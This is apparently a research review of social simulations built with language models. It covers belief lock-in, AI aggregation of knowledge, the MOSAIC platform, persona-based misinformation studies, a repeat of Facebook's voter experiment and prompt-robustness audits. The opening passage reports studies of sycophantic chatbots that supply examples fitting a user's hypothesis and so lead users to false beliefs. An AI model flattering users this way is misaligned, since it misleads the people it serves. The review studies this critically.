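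Even a weaker response would not prove that training on users is responsible, because a chatbot can also entrench a belief within a single conversation, without learning from the population. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a chatbot that gives examples that fit whatever hypothesis the user suggests. A user who treats these examples as independent data is, on average, just as likely to choose each hypothesis afterwards as before, and so gets no closer to the truth. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) cites an analysis in which such flattery leads even an ideal Bayesian user to false beliefs.

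A company could separate these causes by randomly giving some users a chatbot that it regularly retrains on their conversations, and others a version that it retrains equally often on conversations from before chatbots became common. Qiu and colleagues also call for randomised trials and suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. So far, nobody seems to have run the full experiment, repeated the WildChat test on newer records or estimated both trust values.

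### A model without runaway certainty

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, start from the DeGroot model of repeated averaging. Each person gets one signal about the truth at the start and none later. The AI's output a and person i's belief pᵢ then follow

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ αⱼ pⱼ(t)

pᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σ Tᵢⱼ pⱼ(t) + βᵢ a(t).

Here αⱼ is person j's weight in the training data, Tᵢⱼ is i's trust in j, and βᵢ is i's reliance on the AI. A low ρ means the AI updates quickly. The weights in each equation add up to 1, and the model has no variable for certainty, so certainty cannot grow without limit as it does in the lock-in model. Everyone still reaches a consensus, with or without AI. Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether AI moves that consensus closer to the average of all the original signals.

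In a society with a majority and a minority who each talk mostly among themselves, whether the AI improves the consensus depends on how fast it updates. If it updates too fast, practically no single choice of training weights improves the consensus at every level of segregation and AI use considered. If it updates slowly enough, some choices do. Too much weight on the majority always makes the consensus worse, and when the majority is twice the size of the minority, anything over 80% of the training weight is too much. Separate AI systems for each topic, trained on the people who know about it, improve on having no AI.

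The two models point to different dangers and remedies. In Qiu and colleagues' model, whether a false consensus forms depends on the strength of trust and the number of users. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a society can avoid much of the harm by retraining its AI more slowly. Much of the difference comes from whether repeated beliefs make people more certain, which an experiment could measure.

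### Uniform and personalised advice in science

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates 100 scientists who use AI advice to choose research methods. Each scientist makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of each decision depends on several of the others. The AI can advise on only ten of these decisions, such as the choice of software. The other ten might concern animal studies or work with patients. In each round, a scientist copies a more successful contact, asks the AI or tries changing one decision on their own, and keeps the change only if it improves the overall score.

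The uniform version of the AI recommends the most successful scientist's software choices to everyone. Suppose program X scores 0.9 with mice and 0.3 with cell cultures, while program Y scores 0.6 and 0.7. If the leading scientist uses X with mice, the AI also recommends X to a colleague who uses Y with cell cultures. The colleague rejects the advice and wastes a round. The personalised version looks at all of a scientist's decisions and suggests the one software change that would help that scientist most. A randomised version copies the software choices of a random scientist from the top tenth.

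Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with a community without AI. They also varied modularity, which is how far the software decisions can be judged separately from the others.

| Advice | Effect on final success | Effect on diversity during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | better only with high modularity and low to moderate use, otherwise little benefit or harm | about 25% lower on average |
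| Randomised | better with high modularity, otherwise no benefit or harm | lower |
| Personalised | better in a wide range of settings | kept or slightly raised at low rates of use |

The gains from uniform advice often came early. When scientists could explore 15 of the 20 decisions on their own, a community with AI that took an early lead over the one without it frequently fell behind later, because the AI had drawn everyone to a mediocre solution before anyone found a better one. But a loss of diversity sometimes accompanied better results, when the community had converged on a good solution. This is another reason not to treat falling diversity in WildChat as evidence of harm.

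The personalised version differs from the uniform one in several ways, so the team built another that still copies all ten software decisions from one colleague but picks the colleague whose choices best suit the person asking. This version also did much better than uniform advice, which supports their explanation that fitting advice to a scientist's other decisions matters. They varied the number of decisions each scientist can explore, the rate of copying and several other settings, but they do not list the link probability of their random network among them. They also used only connected networks. The number of contacts affects how fast a good or bad solution spreads, so the results should also be checked at different link probabilities.

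These scientists cannot hold false beliefs, because they always know their true score. Bad advice wastes a round but never misleads them. The personalised AI also perfectly predicts the effect of each change it considers. An error-prone version did only slightly worse, but the scientists still recognised and rejected its bad suggestions. Fazelpour and colleagues warn that real personalisation could strengthen people's existing biases, an effect their model leaves out.

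Personalisation could help prevent lock-in under Qiu and colleagues' own formula, although they expect it to replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. A chatbot that learns from only one user has N − 1 = 1, so lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to exceed 1. With a trust of 0.11 in each direction, (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ falls from 1.21 with 100 users to 0.0121 with one. Personalisation would cause lock-in only if it also greatly increased the chatbot's trust in its user or the user's trust in the chatbot. Flattering chatbots might do that, so researchers should measure both trust values again for personalised systems.

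## Social media simulated with language models and compared with people

Qiu and colleagues did not compare their 100 generative agents with people, so their simulation can't show whether people would converge in the same way. Other teams have built whole social media platforms for such agents, and some have checked the agents against surveys or a field experiment. *MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) presents one of these platforms, modelled on X.

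### How a simulated platform works

Each MOSAIC agent starts with a persona, a written description of a person. Liu and colleagues either turn someone's survey answers into a paragraph or draw answers to 23 multiple-choice questions at random. The random personas are all between 18 and 60 years old.

On each agent's turn, the program fills its feed with up to 15 posts from accounts it follows and up to 10 from others, mostly the newest. Each post shows its number of likes, comments and shares, along with any fact-checks. The language model receives the persona, the feed and some of the agent's memories. It then picks from a fixed list of actions, such as liking, sharing, commenting on or flagging a post, and following or unfollowing its author. The program records the choice, updates the counts and stores a new memory. Posts from accounts the agent has followed get a reserved place in its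 later feeds.

A memory reaches the language model only if its relevance is at least 0.3, where

relevance = importance × decay.

A memory's importance starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 for each keyword it contains, such as "love", "failed" or "friend", up to 1. Its decay starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 for each day since the agent last used it. An agent therefore loses a memory without keywords after four days and one with five keywords after seven. These numbers are assumptions about people, like the thresholds in a simple model.

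The starting network is unclear. The main text describes a scale-free network, while an appendix gives each agent a 10% chance of following any other. With 50 agents, the appendix's version would have each agent follow about five others, with no real hubs. This matters because Truong and colleagues found that hubs make a network more vulnerable to low-quality content. The main text also describes new agents joining at every step, but according to the appendix, joining and following were switched off.

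### Agents and people with the same feed

Liu and colleagues recruited 204 people in the United States and built one agent from each person's survey answers. The people and the agents then reacted to the same two fixed snapshots of a feed, which contained 30 posts, about 10% of them false.

| Reaction | Average difference per post | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | people gave 2.17 more | 0.19 |
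| Comments | agents wrote 1.87 more | 0.30 |
| Shares | people shared 0.80 more | 0.04 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents closely mirror people. But a difference that is not statistically significant may still be large. The figures for likes imply a standard error of about 1.6, so people could truly give anywhere from one fewer like per post than the agents to over five more. Sharing, which carries a post through a network, is the only reaction that differs significantly.

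The test also compares only averages, which would have been the same if every agent had received a random participant's persona instead of its own. Comparing each agent with the person it was based on would show whether the personas work. The roughly three false posts are too few to show whether people and agents treat falsehoods alike.

Of 52 demographic groups, 14 differed significantly from their agents on at least one reaction. With three tests per group, chance alone would produce about seven such groups. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents imitate groups better when those groups are common in the training data, but that does not explain why men differed from their agents on both likes and shares. Small groups are also less likely to show a significant difference, even when their agents imitate them poorly.

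### False news that agents hardly share

In the main experiments, agents ran on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since replaced by newer models. Each simulation started with 50 agents and lasted 40 steps, and one news post in ten was false. Some runs had no fact-checking, while in others a separate language model checked posts and removed those it classified as false with high confidence. The table gives the number of likes, comments and shares per post, calculated from the published totals.

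| Language model | True posts, no checks | False posts, no checks | True posts, outside checker | False posts, outside checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.2 | 17.1 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 38.3 | 17.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.0 | 0.9 | 40.7 | 9.7 |

Without fact-checking, agents reacted to true posts three to five times as often as to false ones. A 2018 study of Twitter by Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues found that, among people, false news spread faster and further than true news.

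MOSAIC's result mostly concerns the first step of spreading. In the three runs without fact-checking, only four of the agents' 157 shares were of false posts, although there were 134 such posts. If the agents had ignored truth, about 16 shares would have gone to false posts, so they did avoid falsehoods. But four shares are far too few to measure how fast or how far false news travels.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models skip claims they are unsure about, and that safety training makes them less likely to share doubtful content. The choice of posts may also have contributed. The false posts came from a database of claims, dated up to December 2024, that journalists had already debunked. The true posts were popular, mostly non-political stories from early 2025. A language model may recognise an old hoax that is new to a person.

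They also conclude that fact-checking reduces the spread of false news and increases engagement. With the outside checker, however, engagement with false posts rose in all three models. In the Claude run, engagement with true posts rose almost fourteenfold, but correct fact-checks cannot explain this because, according to the published scores, the checker correctly identified none of the false posts. Perhaps the agents became more active because their instructions or feeds had changed. Notes written by the agents worked better, and with Claude they coincided with no engagement with false posts. Each condition has only one set of counts, so the results don't show how much of this is chance.

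In a separate run with 161 agents, a few accounts attracted most of the engagement. Liu and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.6 and considered this low because studies of real networks report 1.5 to 2.5. But their exponent describes how engagement falls with an account's rank, while the exponents from real networks probably describe the share of accounts at each level. Converting 0.6 to the second kind gives 1 + 1/0.6, or about 2.7, which is close to the real values. This match is still weak evidence that the agents resemble people, because much simpler agents would tend to produce such a pattern if the feed favoured followed accounts.

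### Who believes a false claim, and who shares it

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, using three surveys that asked people whether they believed certain false claims and whether they would share them.

| Survey | People | False claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health, US, 2023 | 486 | 5 | vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals |
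| Climate change, US, 2025 | 377 | 3 | one eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea, 2020 | 708 | 5 | hospitals lacked masks because the government sent them to China |

The surveys had also collected each person's demographic details, attitudes and habits, such as political leaning and social media use. Unusually, they covered personal networks too, including how many people each person talked to and, in some surveys, how many of those contacts knew one another or what their politics were.

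Choi and colleagues put all this into a written profile and asked language models to answer as that person. They used versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4.1 Fast and Olmo 3.1, some with written reasoning and some without, for a total of 13 set-ups. They asked about belief and sharing in separate requests, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit the other. They then averaged the answers from all 13 set-ups and used linear regression to predict belief and sharing from the profiles.

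| Measure | Health | Climate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of belief with sharing, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of belief with sharing, models | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variation in belief explained by profile, people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Variation in belief explained by profile, models | 83% | 76% | 74% |
| Variation in sharing explained by profile, people | 19% | 21% | 4% |
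| Variation in sharing explained by profile, models | 86% | 75% | 58% |
| Correlation of models' with people's answers, belief | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Correlation of models' with people's answers, sharing | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The models' answers were far more predictable than people's, but averaging exaggerates the difference because it cancels out random variation between the set-ups, while each person answered only once. In the extreme case, where everything the profile leaves unexplained varies independently between the 13 set-ups, 83% for the average would correspond to only about 27% for a single set-up, still well above the 7% for people. For belief in the political claims, the same calculation gives 18%, which is below the 23% for people. The set-ups probably share much of this variation, so the true figure for a single set-up should lie between the calculated one and the average.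 Results for individual models would settle this.

The averaging is less likely to explain why the models used the personal networks so little. Among people, both attitudes and networks helped predict who would believe or share a claim. For the models, leaving out all the network information made little or no difference to the predictions, and moving that information from the start of the profile to the end did not change this.

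The models put too much weight on factors such as trust in science, political leaning and social media use. Choi and colleagues examined 42,583 of the models' written explanations, which often mentioned these factors but seldom a person's contacts. Passages from Olmo's open training data linked several of these factors to misinformation. This suggests the models were repeating familiar explanations of who believes falsehoods, but it does not establish what caused the excess weight.

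A stereotyped persona is one whose behaviour follows its group label too closely. Suppose 40% of people with low trust in science believe a claim, compared with 20% of people with high trust, and the groups are equally large. If the figures for agents are 58% and 2%, the overall share is still 30%, so checking only the total would not reveal the error. But a campaign aimed at the low-trust group would look far more worthwhile in the simulation than it is. If like-minded agents are also linked to one another, the claim will saturate one part of the network and hardly reach the rest.

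The near-perfect link between belief and sharing among the agents also makes it harder to test corrections. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people shared 16% of headlines even though they judged them inaccurate, since people also share things to amuse others or to show which side they are on. If agents share only what they believe, a simulated correction that changes their beliefs will also stop them from sharing, but a correction that changes people's beliefs may not.

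The surveys measured stated intentions rather than actual sharing, and the models read descriptions of the climate memes instead of seeing them. A written summary of someone's friends also differs from a feed of their posts. Larooij and Törnberg describe a simulation of Reddit in which generative agents copied early likes and dislikes more than people do. Agents may therefore respond too weakly to a description of their contacts and too strongly to visible reactions, so modellers should test the two separately.

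### A repeat of Facebook's voter experiment

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on 61 million users. Some saw a message encouraging them to vote. Others saw the same message with the faces of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. The message with faces slightly increased turnout, both among the people who saw it and among their friends, while the message alone had no detectable effect.

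Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, repeated the experiment with 20,000 agents. They took demographic profiles from US Census data and the network from Twitter, and matched the two at random. Using a small language model, each agent could then change whom it followed and choose up to seven close friends. Another model gave each agent a political stance, including how often it votes. Agents with more education and more demanding jobs ran on GPT-4.1 and the others on its smaller versions, so the simulation cannot separate the effect of education from that of the language model.

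In each round, active agents saw up to five posts, reacted to them and rated their likelihood of voting on a scale from 0 to 4. The simulated social message appeared directly above the request for a rating. It contained a slogan, the number of users who planned to vote and the ID numbers of up to six of those users whom the agent followed. On election day, the program reminded each agent of its stance and latest rating, and asked whether it had voted.

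Shirani and Bayati ran every scenario five times. When all agents saw the social message, turnout rose by 5.6 percentage points on average. They estimated the message's direct effect by comparing agents who had received it with agents who had not, in runs where it reached 80% of the population in stages. They attributed the rest of the 5.6 points to influence between agents.

| Measure | Facebook | Simulation |
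|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the social message | 0.39 points | 3.9 points |
| Votes gained through others for each vote gained directly | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| Share of all extra votes gained through others | 82% | 30% |
| Effect of the message without friends | none detected | 1.2 points if everyone saw it |

The simulation ranked the two messages correctly, but the simulated direct effect was ten times too large, and the indirect effect was much too small relative to it. Someone using the simulation to plan a campaign would therefore underestimate the importance of reaching people through their friends.

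Shirani and Bayati point out that their agents saw the message for up to 30 days, whereas Facebook showed it on one day. The agents also had no competing demands on their attention and no contact offline, where much political persuasion happens. These explanations are reasonable, but the design may have contributed too. A slogan just above a question could act as a hint to the language model about the expected answer, while the message could influence an untreated agent only through posts and reactions in its feed. The weak indirect effect also fits the finding that language models make little use of information about personal networks.

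### Did the language model already know the result?

The Facebook study appeared in *Nature* in 2012 and became famous, so GPT-4.1's training data very probably included accounts of it. Shirani and Bayati report no test of whether this affected the agents. A model trained on text saying that people vote when their friends do could give the right ranking without simulating any social process. The wrong effect sizes do not rule this out, because a model can reproduce which message worked better without reproducing an effect of 0.39 points.

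This is training-data leakage, the same problem as in simulated echo chambers. Larooij and Törnberg describe other simulations at risk of it, in which fake political news spread faster than other kinds, or personality was related to sharing in the way earlier research had reported.

Leakage is not automatic, however. The training data for the models in MOSAIC surely also included the claim that false news travels faster than true news, yet their agents spread false news more slowly. A model trained on a finding about people in general does not always reproduce it when simulating one person, particularly if its safety training discourages the behavior.

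The cleanest test would use an experiment whose results were published after the model's training data ends. Failing that, researchers could ask the model to describe the study, then change a detail of the simulation that should matter to people, such as showing friends who do *not* plan to vote. They could also give the language model a plain description of the experiment and ask it to predict the outcome. If this prediction is as good as the simulation's, the 20,000 agents and more than 3 million model calls have added nothing to the forecast.

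### How researchers validated 35 simulations

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations in papers up to March 2025 and recorded how each team checked its results. Some papers used more than one main method, so the counts add up to more than 35.

| Main method of validation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with well-known social patterns | 14 |
| Judgement by people or by a language model | 12 |
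| Comparison with data from people | 12 |
| Comparison with other models | 2 |
| Internal consistency | 1 |

Of the 35 papers, 22 relied mainly on subjective assessment, and 15 relied on it alone. One person classified the papers, so a few might be misclassified, but that would hardly change the overall pattern.

Larooij and Törnberg cite evidence that untrained readers struggle to tell a language model's text from a person's, even where a computer finds clear differences. Some teams asked a language model instead of people to judge the simulation, but this is circular, and the model may rate text like its own too highly.

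Objective data do little to validate a simulation if they measure something other than the behavior it is used to study. A simulation of how a ranking algorithm affects sharing needs evidence about sharing, not just evidence that its agents write like people. MOSAIC was compared with 204 people, but they looked at a fixed feed, while its conclusions are about spread and moderation on a changing network.

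Most of the 35 papers also relied on a single run. Nearly all used language models as they come, without further training on data from the people they were meant to represent, so "calibration" mostly meant rewording the instructions until the agents seemed believable. (How much such rewording can change a result is the subject of the next section.)

### Can generative agents replace people?

In the 2025 position paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues list five problems with these simulations: too little diversity, systematic bias, a tendency to please the user, answers that look right but come from a process unlike a human's, and poor performance in new situations. They consider all five tractable and think simulations are already useful for pilot studies and exploration.

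The susceptibility study offers some support for this. For belief in the Korean political claims, the correlation with people's answers was 0.43 for GPT-5.1 but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning. For the health claims, the two were nearly equal, at 0.19 and 0.18. Better models alone may not solve the problem, because simulating a misinformed person requires making the same mistakes as that person. A model that knows more and has had more safety training could be worse at this.

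Piloting an experiment on simulated agents can lead researchers to recruit too few people. A team that had piloted the Facebook experiment on Shirani and Bayati's agents would have chosen the right message, but it would have planned an experiment a hundred times too small and probably found no effect. If about half of all users vote anyway, detecting the agents' effect of 3.9 points takes around 2,600 people in each group, while detecting the 0.39 points found in people takes around 260,000.

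Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, object to the whole approach for most modelling purposes. They argue that generative agents are too detailed to explain a social process and too artificial to represent people. Their example is the Bass model of how a new product spreads. If F is the share of people who already have the product, the share who adopt it next is

(p + qF)(1 − F),

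where p is the influence of advertising and q that of other people. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, 1% adopt at the start and 4.25% once half the population has the product. Researchers can change either number and see what happens.

Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing this formula with conversations between an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. One conversation would have to represent a year of influence. The modeller would have to keep the two on topic, tell them when to decide and supply their memories. Stony would have to be able to change enough to adopt the product, but not so easily that he stopped being a traditionalist. The simulation would produce thousands of pages of dialogue, and the modeller would have no p or q to adjust.

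This is a thought experiment, and some of it applies less to social media. People react to posts within seconds, so one simulated reaction need not represent a year. Researchers can also still vary some settings, as Shirani and Bayati did with the message and the share of agents who saw it.

The point about hidden rules is well supported, however. Shirani and Bayati instruct their agents to prefer likes strongly over replies, to react more to posts near the top of the feed and to base their voting intention on their assigned stance, so much of the behaviour was written into the prompt. Reading the agents' explanations may not reveal these rules. In MOSAIC, 13.5% of the reasons given for flagging a post were positive in tone, and neither the personas nor the topics of posts clearly predicted what became popular.

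The title's "too human" seems wrong for the agents in the susceptibility study, because their answers were more regular than people's. A simple formula reproduced most of the variation in those answers. A modeller could replace the agents with the formula and run it thousands of times with little computation, but it would describe the language models rather than people.

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, are most concerned about the step from individuals to groups. They argue that small errors in individual agents can grow, or make the agents too similar, when many of them interact. For example, if each share of a post leads to 0.90 further shares on average, one initial share will lead to an average total of ten, because 1/(1 − 0.90) = 10. At 0.95, the total will be 20. An error of about 5% in individual behaviour,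 too small to detect in a comparison with 204 people, can therefore double the spread.

This argument is correct, but it may overestimate how realistic the individual agents are. In the susceptibility study, the language models were wrong about individuals even before any of them interacted. Researchers who start with "realistic individuals" need to show that they are realistic in the ways that matter for spread, such as how belief leads to sharing and how much people respond to their friends.

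Taillandier and colleagues consider generative agents well suited to serious games and role play, where the goal is believable conversation. They also accept using the agents to explore ideas if the simulated pattern holds across different seeds, reworded prompts and other language models, and if data could prove it wrong. They do not think current methods support precise forecasts with ordinary language models.

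Taillandier and colleagues recommend hybrids for explaining causes. In a hybrid, a conventional agent-based model controls the simulation and a language model does only a limited part. For example, probabilities measured in a survey could decide who shares a claim, while the language model writes the posts. That would avoid the exaggerated link between belief and sharing. They warn that a rigorous environment can make untested behaviour look more credible than it is, which they call "physics washing". The census profiles and Twitter network in the voter simulation could have this effect, since neither is evidence of how people respond to a message. They also say a hybrid should explain more than a simple rule does. If the wording of the posts doesn't affect who shares them, the language model can be left out.

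## Simulations with language models rerun after small design changes

A modeller who describes each agent in words can write the description as a paragraph or a list, but few papers report trying both. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested such choices in a simulated echo chamber and a simple game. They also propose a procedure for judging how much a simulation's conclusion depends on these choices.

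### An echo chamber with fixed opinions

The simulation has 100 agents, each with a short biography and a stance on stronger regulation of advanced AI, from −2 (strongly opposed) to 2 (strongly in favour). Stances never change, so the simulation can show who interacts with whom but not whether anyone is persuaded. The network has a few hubs and an average of about eight links per agent. In each of 15 rounds, every agent has a 30% chance of becoming active. An active agent sees up to five recent posts by its neighbours, then posts, reposts, replies or does nothing. Each condition had 30 runs. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced.

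The same-group edge ratio, H, is the fraction of reposts and replies that stay within one of three groups: opponents of regulation, undecided agents and supporters. Stance assortativity, r, compares H with E, the ratio that random mixing would produce given how many reposts and replies each group sends and receives:

r = (H − E) / (1 − E).

Suppose two groups are equally active, so E is 0.5. If 60% of interactions stay within a group, r is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. At r = 0 agents mix at random, and at r = 1 they interact only with their own group.

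| Condition | Stance assortativity r | Same-group edge ratio H |
|---|---|---|
| Low starting homophily | 0.142 | 0.462 |
| Medium starting homophily | 0.247 | 0.542 |
| High starting homophily | 0.287 | 0.538 |
| Opponents of regulation as hubs | no significant difference between hub conditions | 0.690 |
| Supporters of regulation as hubs | no significant difference between hub conditions | 0.759 |
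| Feed of 10 posts instead of 5 | 0.277, up from 0.247 | 0.568, up from 0.542 |
| Memory of 4 rounds instead of 2 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Activation probability of 0.5 instead of 0.3 | no significant change | no significant change |

Because H crosses 0.5 between low and medium homophily, Ye and colleagues conclude that a modest increase in homophily turns mostly cross-group contact into something like an echo chamber. But 0.5 is the natural dividing line only for two equal groups. Their model has three groups, and the published values of r and H imply that E was between 0.35 and 0.39, so agents favoured their own group even in the network with the least homophily.

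Part of the effect also comes from the simulation's design. Agents see only their neighbours' posts, so even agents that chose posts at random would interact more with their own group if more of their neighbours belonged to it. A run with such random agents would take very little compute and would show what the language model adds.

All the networks in the hub experiment had medium starting homophily, yet their ratios of 0.69 to 0.76 are far above the 0.542 for medium homophily in the first experiment. That gap is larger than the effect of any change in the table. Ye and colleagues seem to have used one network per condition, so all 30 runs in a condition would share the same links and profiles. If so, the particular networks may explain the gap and some of the difference between levels of homophily.

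### The same tests five months later

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests in October with paired runs, in which both versions of a simulation share a seed. They also report results for three more models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table shows the change in stance assortativity.

| Change | GPT-5.2, May | GPT-5.2, October | Other models, October |
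|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probability from 0.3 to 0.5 | not significant | +0.068 | +0.103 to +0.108 |
| Memory from 2 to 4 rounds | not significant | −0.009, not significant | +0.063 to +0.092 |
| Feed from 5 to 10 posts | +0.030 | +0.001, not significant | +0.008 to +0.015, significant for one model |

Pairing makes small effects easier to detect, which may explain why activation probability now matters. It cannot explain the result for feed size, because that estimate fell almost to zero. The team was right to warn in May that its null results did not prove robustness. The memory results also show the risk of testing a single model, because someone who used only GPT-5.2 would have dismissed a setting that matters in the other three.

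### One persona in three formats

The companion game is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two agents. In each round, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The persona tells agents to maximise their long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. In May, changing the persona from a paragraph to a bulleted list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, about 77 with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 with DeepSeek V3.2.

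The layout seems to matter more than the words. The list is not a word-for-word copy of the paragraph, so wording might explain the difference between those two, but Ye and colleagues also tried a table containing the same four phrases as the list. In October, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with the paragraph, 23% with the list and 97% with the table.

Tests on single agents would have wrongly suggested that switching from the paragraph to the table affects cooperation between agents more than switching to the list. Against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, switching GPT-5.2 to the table changed cooperation by 59 points on average, and switching to the list changed it by 27. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the table changed cooperation by 1 point and the list by 75.

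Profile format also affected the echo chamber. In October the team replaced bulleted profiles with prose and gave each stance in words instead of as a number from −2 to 2, so the change was not purely one of layout. It lowered GPT-5.2's stance assortativity by 0.194, more than the difference between low and high starting homophily in May. It also lowered the same-group edge ratio by 0.051 with GPT-5.2 but raised it by 0.072 with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

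### Social conditions and artefacts

Real communities differ in how many like-minded contacts people have, so a result that appears only at high homophily may be true of some communities and not others. But a result that depends on whether the agents are described in bullet points is probably an artefact of the simulation, because that formatting doesn't correspond to any difference between real communities.

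Some settings are hard to classify as either social conditions or arbitrary choices. Ye and colleagues treat feed size and activation probability as irrelevant to a claim about echo chambers, but real platforms differ in how many posts people see, and users differ in how often they log in. The effect of feed size in May limits where the claim holds if feed size is a social condition, but casts doubt on the claim itself if feed size is an arbitrary setting. Researchers should therefore classify each setting before they see the results.

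### A TRAILS audit of one claim

TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations) is Ye and colleagues' checklist of 13 kinds of choice a modeller can vary. Eight concern the design, such as the language model, the memory and the network. The other five concern how the program presents a fixed design to the language model, such as the profile format or the order of instructions.

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that people who disagree about AI regulation interact mainly with their own side. The audit starts with a precise criterion, such as H being above 0.5. The researcher then lists the choices to vary and marks each as a social condition or an arbitrary setting. Before running anything, they also fix the alternatives, the language models, the number of runs and the precision required. After the runs, they report the size and uncertainty of each effect and reach one of four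 verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example for this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | the claim holds in every version tested, with enough tests and precision | H stays above 0.5 throughout |
| Scope-limited | the claim holds only under some social conditions | H is below 0.5 at low starting homophily |
| Implementation-sensitive | the claim depends on an arbitrary setting | H drops below 0.5 when profiles are in prose |
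| Inconclusive | the tests are too few or too imprecise | the margin of error for H includes 0.5 |

The May results for homophily make the claim scope-limited, which was also the team's verdict. In October, the team called the presence of an echo chamber inconclusive because they had not set a criterion for it. If H was 0.542 with bulleted profiles, as in May, then writing the profiles in prose would reduce it to about 0.49, based on the effect measured in October, and the claim would be implementation-sensitive. That verdict should take priority over scope-limited, because there is little point in listing the social conditions for a result that disappears when the profiles are written in prose.

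Whether a claim holds can depend on the criterion used to test it. If the researcher had required only that r be above zero, the claim would have held at all three levels of homophily.

### Rewording a prompt when the right answer is known

Neither experiment by Ye and colleagues can show which format is correct. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by asking language models to imitate the Hegselmann–Krause rule, whose formula gives the correct answer. They mainly used Llama 2, which is now long out of date. They placed 20 agents on random networks and gave them opinions on free markets and planned economies. Each agent read posts by neighbours whose opinions fell within its confidence bound and wrote an updated opinion, which a further prompt converted into a score from −5 to 5.

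The team changed only this last prompt. One version slightly reworded a question about which side a post takes. Another asked for the score directly instead of the side first and then the strength. The table shows how often the side was wrong, counting "neutral" as a side.

| Link probability p | Original prompt | Reworded question | Direct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15.7% | 26.3% | 58.0% |
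| 0.5 | 15.5% | 18.4% | 55.8% |
| 0.9 | 9.2% | 23.2% | 48.4% |
| 1.0 | 11.8% | 44.0% | 49.3% |

Ju and colleagues describe the rise from 11.8% to 44.0% and 49.3% as an average, but these figures are for p = 1.0 alone. The average across the four networks rises from 13% to 28% and 53%. Rewording the question therefore has a smaller effect than they suggest, and at p = 0.5 the effect is only three points.

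These changes affected how the program reads an agent's opinion, not how the agent forms it. A modeller could therefore find this kind of error with little effort by scoring a few hundred posts by hand and comparing the results with the program's scores. In a normal simulation, a misread opinion would also determine whom the agent listens to next. In this one, the error could not build up because every step started again from the correct opinions.

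Ju and colleagues also removed line breaks and apostrophes from all the prompts. With Llama 3, this reduced the average error from 2.1 to 1.2 points on the 11-point scale.

### Epidemic simulations that tolerate some rewording

*Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (Williams and Hosseinichimeh, 2026) found more stability in a simulated epidemic. Each day, ChatGPT decides whether each of 100 agents stays home, based on the agent's traits, its symptoms and the share of the town that caught the virus the day before. The table shows how much each change affected the share of agents who went out, at a given level of new infections.

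| Change | Effect on going out |
|---|---|
| "is aware of" the virus instead of "knows about" it | −1.5 points, not significant |
| "learns" about the virus instead of "knows" | −10 points |
| the agent already has enough savings | +9 points |
| only women's names | 0 points, not significant |
| all agents named Jose or Maria | −2 points, not significant |

The two changes that affected the results also changed the meaning of the scenario. Someone who has just learned about a virus may be more cautious than someone who has known about it for weeks. Savings are a social condition that could also affect behavior, although their effect was the opposite of what Williams and Hosseinichimeh had expected.

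The evidence for stability is limited. The study tested one pair of close synonyms, with five runs per version. Its regression also treats each day as a separate observation, although days within a run depend on one another, so the true margins of error are wider than the reported ones. Changing the synonym could still shift the results by a few points.

This result may differ from the prisoner's dilemma result because a fever or a surge in cases gives an agent a strong reason to stay at home, however the prompt is worded. The agents also don't read each other's messages, so a small change in one agent's behaviour can affect the others only through infections and the daily case count.

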